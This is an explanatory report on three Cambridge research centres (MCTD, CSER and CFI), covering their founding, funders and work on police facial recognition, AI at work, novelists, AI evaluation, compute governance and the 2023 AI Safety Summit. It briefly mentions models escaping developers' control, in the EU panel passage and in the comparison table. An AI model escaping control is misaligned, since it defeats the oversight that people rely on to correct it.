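# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and Cambridge's Existential Risk Centres

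## What are the three centres, and who hosts and pays for them?

Three research centres at the University of Cambridge study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects, or might affect, society. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD), founded in 2020, studies the power of technology companies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, studies threats to humanity's survival, including AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016, studies AI broadly, from unfair algorithms already in use to machines that might one day outthink people.

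Researchers who study AI's effects often sort themselves, or are sorted by others, into two communities. AI ethics grew around fairness, rights and accountability. Much of its work concerns harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased policing, worse working conditions, disinformation and the unlicensed use of creative work. AI safety grew around preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. Part of that community worries above all about existential risk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) uses to mean a risk of human extinction or of a collapse of civilisation. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines the term more narrowly, as a threat to the existence of the entire species, which excludes a collapse that leaves survivors.

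Only CSER is an existential risk centre in the strict sense. CFI began as a CSER proposal and still shares a programme with CSER, but most of its work has little to do with extinction, so the three centres do not divide neatly into ethics (MCTD) and safety (CSER and CFI).

### CSER and its change of director

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. According to the centre's *About us* page, they wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing humanity's long-term future. The first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. The centre works on biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

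Sources disagree about who directs CSER because the post changed hands twice in under two years. In *CSER new Director* (2023), CSER announced the historian Matthew Connelly, of Columbia University, as director from July 2023. By late 2024 Columbia had offered Connelly a post as vice dean for AI initiatives, and CSER was looking for a successor. Its job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered an initial one-year term, with a permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience.

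S.M. (Sonja) Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over as director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge published an interview with her, *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. The 2026 staff list in the Institute's *People* also names her as director. Pages that name Connelly are older.

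Amadae's main subject is nuclear war. In the interview she worried that leaders with about 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision "might default to AI systems", some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. She is also finishing a book on what she calls computational tyranny, the way digital media increasingly envelop human communication and social relations. That subject would also fit at MCTD.

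### CFI, a CSER proposal with a wider brief

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, helped develop the proposal for CFI, and in December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years to carry it out. The planners wanted a separate institution from the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015) that the new centre would focus chiefly on making AI safe and beneficial in the long run, but would have "a broader remit" than CSER, whose work on AI centred on catastrophe and superintelligence. His example of a near-term problem was lethal autonomous weapons, a different kind of concern from biased hiring software or working conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, both among the best-known people in AI safety, were partners outside Cambridge.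 Murray Shanahan led the branch at Imperial College London.

CFI opened in October 2016 with Price as its head. In an early account, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price counted ten projects. One concerned how to align AI reliably with human values, a standard problem of AI safety. Others dealt with the fairness of machine learning, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about AI. The current list, in CFI's *About the project*, is longer and more political. It includes algorithmic transparency, automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI, "AI-amplified injustice" and the natural environment. *About the project* lists Imperial and Berkeley as the partner sites and no longer includes Oxford.

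The website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists one programme on the long-term safety of AI. CFI also runs programmes on the nature of intelligence in machines, humans and other animals, on the cultural assumptions behind AI and their consequences for social justice, on fairness and accountability in systems now in use, and on AI in creative work. Most of its work is therefore not about existential risk.

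Two people lead it. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced Rachel Adams as executive director in *Dr Rachel Adams*. She founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which promotes inclusive and equitable governance of AI. The philosopher Stephen Cave is academic director.

### MCTD and the power of technology companies

MCTD has different origins. John Naughton, technology columnist of the *Observer* and author of a history of the internet, writes on his website, Memex 1.1, that he founded the centre in 2020 with Steven Connor, a professor of English. Connor directed the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), the Cambridge institute that housed MCTD. The centre formally launched in September 2021.

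The founders of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy were concerned with digital technology in general. The centre began as a five-year programme on what digital technologies mean for constitutional democracy, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH*. One aim was to help journalists cover the industry better, in cooperation with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and the *Economist*. Its *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022) lists four themes: public understanding of technology, work, the environmental impact of technology, and trust. The centre then had eight staff under Gina Neff, who is still executive director.

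On its website, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy now states its founding conviction that "the uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies" threatens democracy and the natural environment. Like CSER, MCTD thinks in terms of major threats, but the two differ on what is threatened and by whom. MCTD starts from companies that already hold power, while CSER starts from the worst foreseeable outcomes and works back to their causes.

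### The institute that houses two of them

CSER and CFI both belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the University launched in November 2023 within its School of Arts and Humanities. The third member is the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems as well as study them. According to the Institute's *About* page, putting the centres in one place fosters collaboration between them. Cave was the Institute's first director and is now its co-director. In *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, which the University published to mark the launch, he warned about worst-case scenarios from generative AI, and his CFI colleague Dorian Peters talked about designing software that respects users' autonomy and mental health.

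The closest formal tie is AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a research programme that CFI and CSER run jointly. By its own description, its researchers try to work out how developments in AI could have long-lasting or extreme effects on society. Because nobody knows how the technology will develop, they look for measures likely to do good across many possible futures, then work with governments, companies and civil society to get those measures adopted. An undated directory entry, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as programme director. AI:FAR is the part of CFI closest to CSER's mission, and CFI also houses programmes on fairness and social justice.

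MCTD is not a member of the Institute and stayed at CRASSH until the summer of 2026, but the two sides are more closely connected than this suggests. CRASSH also supported the bid for CFI, and Price said in 2015 that such an ambitious proposal could not have succeeded without it. Before MCTD existed, Naughton had helped to lead a five-year project on conspiracy theories and democracy at CRASSH, which the Leverhulme Trust also funded.

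On 20 July 2026 MCTD joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), which works with a global network of business leaders and policymakers. In the announcement, CISL (2026) set out a plan to help businesses "navigate the AI transition" with MCTD's research on governance, and promised new work on sustainable AI economies. Neff described the move as "another avenue for us to translate research into impact". The match looks odd on paper, because MCTD warns against the power of technology companies and CISL works largely through companies. But most businesses buy AI rather than build it, and their interests may well differ from those of the suppliers. It is too early to judge what effect the partnership will have, if any.

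### Who pays

The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, has supported MCTD from the start. In 2020 it committed A$20 million, about US$14 million, to a Tech Impact Network of five university centres in Britain, Australia and the United States, according to Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*. One member, the University of California, Los Angeles, received $2.9 million, as MyNewsLA's *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* reported in August 2020. Cambridge's share may have been similar, but the UCLA award does not establish that.

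Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, said it had surveyed work on the ethics of AI and digital technology and found "a massive problem of industry capture", by which she meant research that had come too close to the companies it studied. The network would support independent critics instead. In *TORCH's Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*, the University of Oxford described the network's members as "banding together to tackle lawlessness in the technology ecosystem".

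The foundation made a new gift of £3 million over three years when MCTD moved to CISL. MCTD's *Digital Good Network* also lists the centre as a member of the research network of that name, which the University of Sheffield leads. The Economic and Social Research Council funds the network with £4 million of public money, which is for all the members together.

CFI had the most secure start. Leverhulme gave it £10 million over ten years, or £1 million a year. Minderoo's new gift to MCTD has the same annual rate, though prices were lower in 2016 and CFI had partners at three other universities. Ten years from CFI's opening in October 2016 ended in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written in 2015 that the centre would try "to build longer-lasting funding on top of this", but it is unclear how far it has succeeded. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*,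 online in September 2026, appeals to philanthropists and companies for support and names no successor to the Leverhulme grant. The Mercator Foundation in Germany does finance a project on just and sustainable AI within CFI's *AI* programme on innovation and practice. CFI probably now relies on a mixture of smaller grants and gifts, with no single funder giving as much as Leverhulme did.

CSER has relied on grants and gifts for longer. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records that the foundation has financed CSER's project on that subject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, records a $1 million grant in its *University of Cambridge* and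 adds that earlier support had let CSER create a five-year post for its director. Connelly left that post after less than two years, and the centre could then offer only a one-year contract. The centre writes in its appeal for gifts, *Support us*, that "none of this would be possible without the backing of donors". Under the condition in the job advertisement, a successful degree course would strengthen the case for a permanent director.

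### A funder with a foot on each side

The Minderoo Foundation is interested in both corporate power and human survival, although separate research communities study them. It now employs a Head of Existential Threats, Tim Rutherford, and a senior adviser on the same subject, Michelle Park. Both took part when the foundation brought experts on AI safety, governance, economics and national security to Parliament House in Canberra on 14 May 2026. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and two other ministers attended.

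The priorities from the meeting combine the two agendas. The Minderoo Foundation's report, *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026), includes a better-resourced AI Safety Institute and a national capacity to test AI models, along with privacy reform, a legal duty of care for digital platforms and a fair share for creators whose work trains AI. The report also presents safeguards as a way to speed up AI adoption and attract data centres, which is a very different emphasis from the 2020 network's talk of lawlessness.

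The foundation's interest in large-scale risk predates MCTD. In 2019 it began to support a dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University organised. Participants in such talks, known as Track II, can speak freely because they do not negotiate for their governments. The Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* credits the dialogue with aligning the terms that the two sides use, and notes that an agreement to keep humans in charge of decisions on nuclear weapons followed. The timing suggests that the talks may have contributed to the agreement, but does not prove it. In 2026 the foundation and Tsinghua met officials, scientists and industry leaders in Shanghai to discuss cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

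The Minderoo Foundation sees no conflict between the two kinds of work. Its *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* puts the Shanghai meeting and the support for MCTD's partnership with CISL under one heading, as parts of the same effort on risks that cross borders. MCTD's principal donor therefore pays for work on both corporate power and catastrophic risk, though this is not evidence that it steers MCTD's research towards existential risk or away from it.

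## What does each centre study, and what does it ask governments to do?

MCTD's research usually starts with people already affected by AI systems, such as passers-by filmed by police cameras or novelists whose books were used to train chatbots. CSER and AI:FAR more often ask what governments could control before harm occurs.

### MCTD's audit of police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photographed face with a database of known faces. In October 2022 Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD), published an audit of how police forces in England and Wales had used it. She based her standards on legislation, court rulings and official guidance, and consulted more than 30 stakeholders, including police organisations. At the launch, she said she had designed the audit for regulators, campaigners and other outsiders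 because they could be impartial (MCTD, *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology*, 2022).

The audit is a scorecard with four groups of questions. They cover compliance with the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act; the accuracy of the software, including for people of colour; how officers check its matches and who is accountable for mistakes; and oversight by independent experts and the public. Most audits of algorithms had paid less attention to law and ethics, and *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2023), the project's conference paper, was meant to help close that gap.

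Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to three deployments, and all three failed. South Wales Police had trialled live facial recognition between 2017 and 2019, once at a peaceful protest. Its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted, and its ethics body had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. The Court of Appeal had already ruled this trial unlawful in 2020.

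The Metropolitan Police ran its own live trial from 2016 to 2019. It tested the software for bias but did not publish the results. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* reports that the force also failed to record the demographics of the people its officers stopped or arrested, which made it hard to check for racial profiling. Greenberg's *UK Police Use of Facial Recognition Found to be ‘Unethical’* reports that, according to the audit, a court would probably have ruled against this trial too if someone had brought a case.

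In the third deployment, South Wales officers used a phone app from December 2021 to March 2022 to photograph people they had stopped and check them against a watchlist. Radiya-Dixit saw improvements, but the force was still keeping images of people without convictions.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) called on police to stop using the technology in publicly accessible spaces, arguing that the law left a gap and that the forces had not met even minimum standards. Fraser Sampson, then the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the audit but objected that some use of the technology must be able to pass it, or the standards would be ideals that everyone knew were unattainable. Radiya-Dixit thought that a deployment might pass one day, but doubted that current practice came close.

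The Metropolitan Police complained that the researchers had not spoken to it, and pointed to the legal and equality documents it had published since its trial. The software had also changed. After new tests by the National Physical Laboratory, MCTD acknowledged "a substantial improvement" in accuracy, in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023). That improvement weakens one part of the audit but has little bearing on the rest, such as whether police publish bias tests or compensate people whom officers wrongly stop.

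The government eventually chose regulation over a ban. On 4 November 2026 it announced an independent watchdog, mandatory bias testing and a specific law allowing police to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans and credits fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in six months. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime there fell 10.5% from the previous year, though comparing two years cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

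MCTD therefore got much of the oversight it wanted, but not the ban. It is hard to tell how much the audit contributed, because a House of Lords committee and a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, had also found the law inadequate, and the government held a public consultation before deciding.

### The bill on AI at work

In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. MCTD describes itself as a co-producer in *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024), and Neff co-chaired the advisory committee. Two barristers, Allen and Masters, wrote the text. In *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, they credit MCTD with helping to administer the project and describe the policy as the TUC's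 own. The bill is therefore better evidence of the policies MCTD supports than of its research findings.

Most of the bill applies to "high-risk decision-making", meaning any decision about a worker or jobseeker that an AI system takes or supports and that could have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Before using AI for such decisions, an employer would have to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment describing the system, the data, the logic behind the decisions and the risks to safety, equality, privacy and human rights. The employer would repeat the assessment at least once a year and begin consulting any recognised union at least a month before the system went into use. Workers could demand a personal explanation of a decision that harmed them and have a human reconsider it. They would enforce these rights in employment tribunals.

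The section on discrimination would require an employer to prove that its system does not discriminate. An employer would have a defence if it had neither built nor modified the system and had audited it thoroughly before use. That would give employers a strong reason to question their suppliers closely. Very small firms could be exempt from parts of the law.

MCTD's summary overstates one provision, describing it as an outright workplace ban on emotion recognition software, which infers feelings or intentions from faces, voices and other biometric data. The text by Allen and Masters bans this software only in high-risk decisions that may be to a worker's detriment.

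The case for the bill relied partly on public opinion. Fortune's *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI* (2024) reported that, in polling for the TUC, 77% of respondents opposed the use of AI in hiring decisions and 86% opposed it in firing decisions. These figures show that the proposals might be popular, but legislators would also need to know how often people have unfairly lost or been denied a job because of an algorithm. The bill had no government backing when the law firm Linklaters reviewed it soon afterwards in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*, though the firm thought it could be influential.

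### The report on novelists

Clementine Collett, a research fellow at MCTD, studied people in British fiction who fear for their trade. Between February and May 2025 she surveyed 332 people: 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 other publishing professionals. She also held interviews, focus groups and a forum in Cambridge.

Of the novelists surveyed, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Generative AI had already reduced their income, 39% said, often because they had lost the copywriting or translation work that supported their novel writing, and 85% expected it to reduce their income in future. Respondents considered romance writers the most at risk from AI. Yet a third of the novelists used AI, mainly to look things up, and 80% of all respondents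 agreed that it benefits parts of society.

These are beliefs and self-reports. A novelist whose income has fallen may not know whether AI is the reason, and writers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Collett's evidence is stronger on what people in publishing want. Companies have trained language models on millions of books from pirate libraries, and 59% of the novelists said they knew their work had been used. In late 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies use published work unless its owner opted out. Of all respondents, 83% thought this would be bad for publishing, and 86% preferred an opt-in system, under which companies would ask first and pay. Almost half of the novelists wanted a union or society to negotiate licences for everyone.

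In *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, Collett (2025) asks the government for such a licensing system and for detailed disclosure of training data, without which authors can hardly enforce their rights. She also wants creative writing without AI in schools. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting of 20 writers, publishers, lawyers and parliamentarians, where MCTD's partner in the research raised the subject.

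### CFI on films, tests and European law

CFI's work on narratives is based on the idea that stories affect who builds AI and what the public expects of it. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney examined 142 influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020. They found 116 AI researchers on screen, of whom nine, or 8%, were women. Estimates of women's share of the real workforce are closer to a fifth. The study documents the stereotype thoroughly but does not measure whether it keeps women out of the profession, though Cave and his colleagues think this is likely. Film-makers could do more to change the stereotype than governments could.

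Another group at CFI studies how to measure intelligence. Companies usually advertise a model with its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but one overall score shows little about where the model will fail. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues at several institutions proposed an alternative in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They defined 18 scales for what a question requires, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, and had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale. They then tested 15 models and measured each model's ability on a scale as roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

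The team used these profiles to predict whether a leading model of the time would answer a new question correctly, and was right in about 88% of cases. It also found that some benchmarks test abilities other than those their designers intended. A logic test, for instance, may also require much specialist knowledge. The method still depends on a language model to do the rating, and success on questions with known answers is weaker evidence about long tasks that a model carries out on its own. In an earlier article in *Science*, Hernández-Orallo and others had asked developers to publish results question by question so that outsiders could do this kind of analysis.

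Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo now advise a regulator as members of the Scientific Panel under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The other current CFI member on the panel is Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom it nominated as its chair. Two former members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, also belong to it, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *CFI members EU scientific panel*.

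The experts advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on how to test and classify them. They can also send it a formal alert about a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models and about AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their advice is not CFI policy, but it is probably the closest that any work by the three centres' researchers comes to enforcing a binding law on frontier AI.

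### CSER and AI:FAR on chips and the AI race

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024, proposed that governments regulate AI through its hardware. Its 19 authors included Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER and CFI, and the first two listed were Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Outsiders can detect these sites, count the chips and refuse to supply more. Very few companies can make the chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years, so developers at the frontier could not easily do without the chips.

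The report distinguishes three uses of this control. Governments could see who is building what, for instance through an international register of AI chips. They could direct computing power to research of public benefit. They could also enforce rules, perhaps by limiting how many chips can be linked together or by requiring several parties to consent to a dangerous training run. The report presents many of these ideas as possibilities to explore, and warns that they could invade privacy or concentrate power. It proposes exempting small-scale computing.

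Governments have since both introduced and dropped rules based on computing power. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, President Biden had ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May his administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Better algorithms now get more ability out of the same chips, a problem the report anticipated, and many models use a lot of computing power after training, while they work on an answer. A threshold for training alone is therefore a rougher guide to danger than it was in early 2024, although the supply of chips is still highly concentrated.

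The report's authorship would also invite some suspicion at MCTD, whose main funder set up its network of centres partly to escape industry capture. Several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI. They had inside knowledge of the subject, and their proposals would have constrained their own employer, but a reader has reason to ask which options such a group would leave out.

American company leaders and politicians often speak of a race with China to build superintelligence, and give it as a reason not to regulate. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh compared such statements with what was publicly known of Chinese policy and found little evidence that China was in that race. He worries that the talk will start one, and favours cooperation between the two countries. Public documents are only a partial guide to a government's intentions, which can also change quickly.

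### The three centres on five points

The centres differ most clearly in whose harm they study. MCTD can usually identify an affected group, and often individuals who are willing to be interviewed. CSER studies risks whose potential victims include everyone, so the stakes are higher, but it is harder to find people who can describe the harm from experience. The people CFI considers range from women in computing to anyone who trusts a test score.

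The centres also explain harm differently. MCTD generally attributes it to institutions that use a system without being accountable for it, and the audit found many problems unrelated to the algorithm. CSER and AI:FAR focus on the system's capabilities and the competition that pushes its developers to rush. CFI may attribute harm to a cultural habit or to ignorance of what a model can do.

MCTD often works from facts and CSER from forecasts, because CSER studies catastrophes that have not happened. But the best-known number in Collett's MCTD report, 51%, is a forecast by novelists, and CSER's hardware report builds on a supply chain that anyone can inspect.

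MCTD mostly looks to Parliament and the courts for rights that an individual or a union can enforce. CSER and AI:FAR want governments to work together to regulate a small number of companies before harm occurs. CFI's evaluation researchers offer regulators a better way to evaluate AI systems.

Suppose a company releases a new general-purpose language model. The following table illustrates this case using the centres' published work. None of the centres has assessed this imaginary model.

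| | MCTD | CFI | CSER and AI:FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Novelists whose books the company copied; staff whom an employer ranks with the model | People who rely on the model for tasks at which it fails | Potentially everyone, if the model helps to make a weapon or escapes control |
| What causes the harm? | Training without permission; employers who consult nobody | Headline scores that hide weaknesses | Dangerous capabilities, and haste to beat a rival |
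| What counts as evidence? | Records of training data, surveys of income, audits of decisions at work | Results for each test question, and the abilities it requires | Computing power used, tests for dangerous capabilities, past incidents |
| Who should act? | Parliament, tribunals, a licensing body for authors | Independent evaluators and the AI Office | Governments jointly, with chipmakers and data centres |
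| By what means? | Opt-in licences, risk assessments, human reconsideration | Detailed publication of results, better tests | Reporting above a threshold, limits on the largest training runs |

### Where the demands meet and where they compete

The proposals in all three columns would require the company to disclose information. Collett asks for the contents of the training data, the hardware report asks for the amount of computing power used, and Hernández-Orallo asks for the results of each test. A regulator could request all of this in one letter. The centres' researchers also generally agree that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems, and the main proposals from MCTD and AI:FAR would need binding rules to work.

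They would compete most directly at the AI Office in Brussels. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The office supervises both sets of duties, so a specialist reviewing a company's data summary has less time for loss-of-control tests. The Scientific Panel's advice may favour work on systemic risks, because the Commission's list of its members' expertise includes dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power, but not copyright.

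There is less conflict in Britain, because MCTD's demands go to employment tribunals and a police watchdog, which would have no part in controlling frontier models. The centres' proposals would compete for time in Parliament and over the design of any general law on AI. A law that regulated AI by computing power alone, as a reader of the hardware report might suggest, would not cover face-matching software or most hiring tools, because they need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a frontier model.

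## Where have the centres met, and what did the 2023 AI Safety Summit show?

There is no record of an event that all three centres organised, and MCTD has had little public contact with the other two. An MCTD researcher appeared on a podcast made by CFI researchers, and in 2026 the directors of MCTD and CSER chaired sessions at the same conference. MCTD has usually worked with other partners in Cambridge.

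### A podcast, a UN submission and two conferences

Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, two of the CFI researchers who counted the women scientists in films about AI, host *The Good Robot*, a podcast on feminism and technology. In April 2023 they interviewed Louise Hickman of MCTD about stenographers, who use shorthand keyboards to caption live speech. MCTD's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) describes their conversation about the political decisions behind captioning.

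The hosts of The Good Robot have also interviewed critics of existential risk research. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, the guests object that this way of thinking treats genocides as less important than mass extinctions and ignores history when it speculates about the future. The hosts may not agree, but they are CFI researchers who have given a platform to sharp criticism of ideas that colleagues at AI:FAR, which is also part of CFI, take seriously.

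In the same month as Hickman's interview, MCTD sent evidence to the United Nations for the Global Digital Compact, a planned set of shared principles for digital technology. Its *Evidence submitted to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) is presented as "cross-Cambridge evidence" and names 17 participants. Ten were MCTD staff or affiliates. The other seven came from places such as the university library, a centre for human rights and a brain research unit, and none was listed under CFI or CSER. One held a fellowship at Jesus College from the Leverhulme Trust, which also funded CFI.

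CSER's researchers might well have agreed with part of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Global Digital Compact Evidence* (2023). The submission calls for binding AI law based on the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a serious threat before it is fully proven. It also calls for global oversight of AI's "exceptional threats", with authority to ban technologies that are too dangerous.

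MCTD published its 2023 policy brief on generative AI with Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy and ai@cam, a university-wide AI programme. The economist Diane Coyle, Bennett Professor of Public Policy, sat on MCTD's advisory board. MCTD's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) names 12 staff and seven board members, and mentions no post at CFI or CSER for any of them. The report does not name most of MCTD's 30 affiliates, so some of them may have held posts at CFI or CSER.

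In April 2024 MCTD held a conference for 110 invited guests at Magdalene College. CRASSH records keynotes by Payal Arora and Wendy Chun and three panels on technology and democracy. MCTD's *Schedule* (2024) lists working groups on disinformation, employment law, intellectual property, climate goals and other subjects, but none on existential risk. It does not name the panellists, so it is unclear whether anyone from CFI or CSER spoke.

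Extinction came up on the opening panel as a story that does harm. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, argued that people lose confidence when they hear that AI is a matter for experts and "might destroy humanity, or at least take our jobs". They then leave AI to those who already feel competent, she explains in *The Technology and Democracy Conference*. Her objection applies equally to warnings about extinction and unemployment, and MCTD's own research has publicised novelists' fears of being replaced.

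The clearest contact between MCTD and CSER came at the Cambridge Disinformation Summit in April 2026, where MCTD was one of four hosts. Neff chaired a session on an index that MCTD had developed with a Brazilian laboratory to measure how far 15 social media platforms let outsiders see their data. Amadae, CSER's director, chaired a separate panel on the risks of people's attachments to media figures and machines, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Disinformation Summit (2026)*.

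That year's theme was systemic risk, which the organisers defined as potential "major or whole-system failure" through interconnected or cascading effects. This is close to CSER's view of catastrophe and may explain Amadae's presence. The 2025 summit's theme was how well interventions work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Disinformation Summit (2025)* lists nobody under CFI or CSER, although MCTD hosted a session that year too.

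### The summit and the Fringe

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's stated objectives included a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and a process for international cooperation on safety. Officials had singled out the risks of misuse and loss of control, and some campaign groups complained that this neglected more immediate risks to individuals. On 23 October, Neff joined a Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy webinar on whether the summit's priorities were right, *Perspectives on AI Risks in Light of the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023).

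Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who had objected to the attention given to existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. The summit's discussions were narrower than the declaration and mostly concerned frontier models.

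The AI Fringe, a separate series of events, ran from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes it as completely independent of the summit and open to communities that such discussions had often left out. One founding partner was Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research consortium whose strategy group Neff chaired.

Neff had access to official and industry circles that few of the people affected by the systems MCTD studies would have had. In the week before the summit, she discussed AI's risks to science with a minister at the Royal Society, and heard Prime Minister Rishi Sunak speak there the next day. During summit week, she went to a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters and a dinner that the company's head of policy co-hosted.

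### Neff on what the agenda left out

Neff (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Diary*, wrote that Britain needed people with the skills to work with AI, regulators with the capacity to oversee it in their own sectors, and legislation fit for the new problems. She wrote that these were the policies people cared about, but that none of them was "on the table" at Bletchley. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises her interview with Andrew Marr, in which she asked for more attention to how AI was already affecting information, jobs and communities.

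On the summit's opening day Neff also spoke on BBC radio about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This harm straddled the two sides of the argument because it was already happening but was also a form of misuse, one of the government's two main concerns.

Neff cited no survey to show what people cared about most. She may have been right, but public concern is only one guide to what an international summit should discuss. Britain can train its workers and strengthen its regulators without other countries' agreement, whereas it has little control over models that foreign companies build. That is a reasonable case for a narrow agenda at Bletchley, provided the government dealt with the other issues at home.

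Neff also saw value in the international work, because AI crosses borders and no country could manage it alone. She wrote on the eve of the summit that it would help with "important horizon scanning of the safety concerns". She was glad that the social scientists Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson would be there to represent approaches that consider technology and society together.

She was more troubled by who could not take part. Neff recounts that at the Fringe, Linda Bonyo, founder of a network called Lawyers Hub, described her own journey to Britain and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa.

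### Ó hÉigeartaigh on what should follow

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of AI:FAR, was more enthusiastic about the summit's central subject. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he called the agreement on frontier risks "much-needed progress" but only a first step. He was concerned about how fast AI was improving, because later systems might help people carry out large cyberattacks or design chemical weapons. He did not think GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was especially worrying.

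"We cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation," he wrote. He wanted regulators with the expertise and power to intervene at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines, instead of only approving a finished product. Governments would have to decide which standards needed to be international and which they could set themselves. He welcomed China's presence at Bletchley but noted that most of the world was absent, and wanted countries in the Global South to have a say at later summits.

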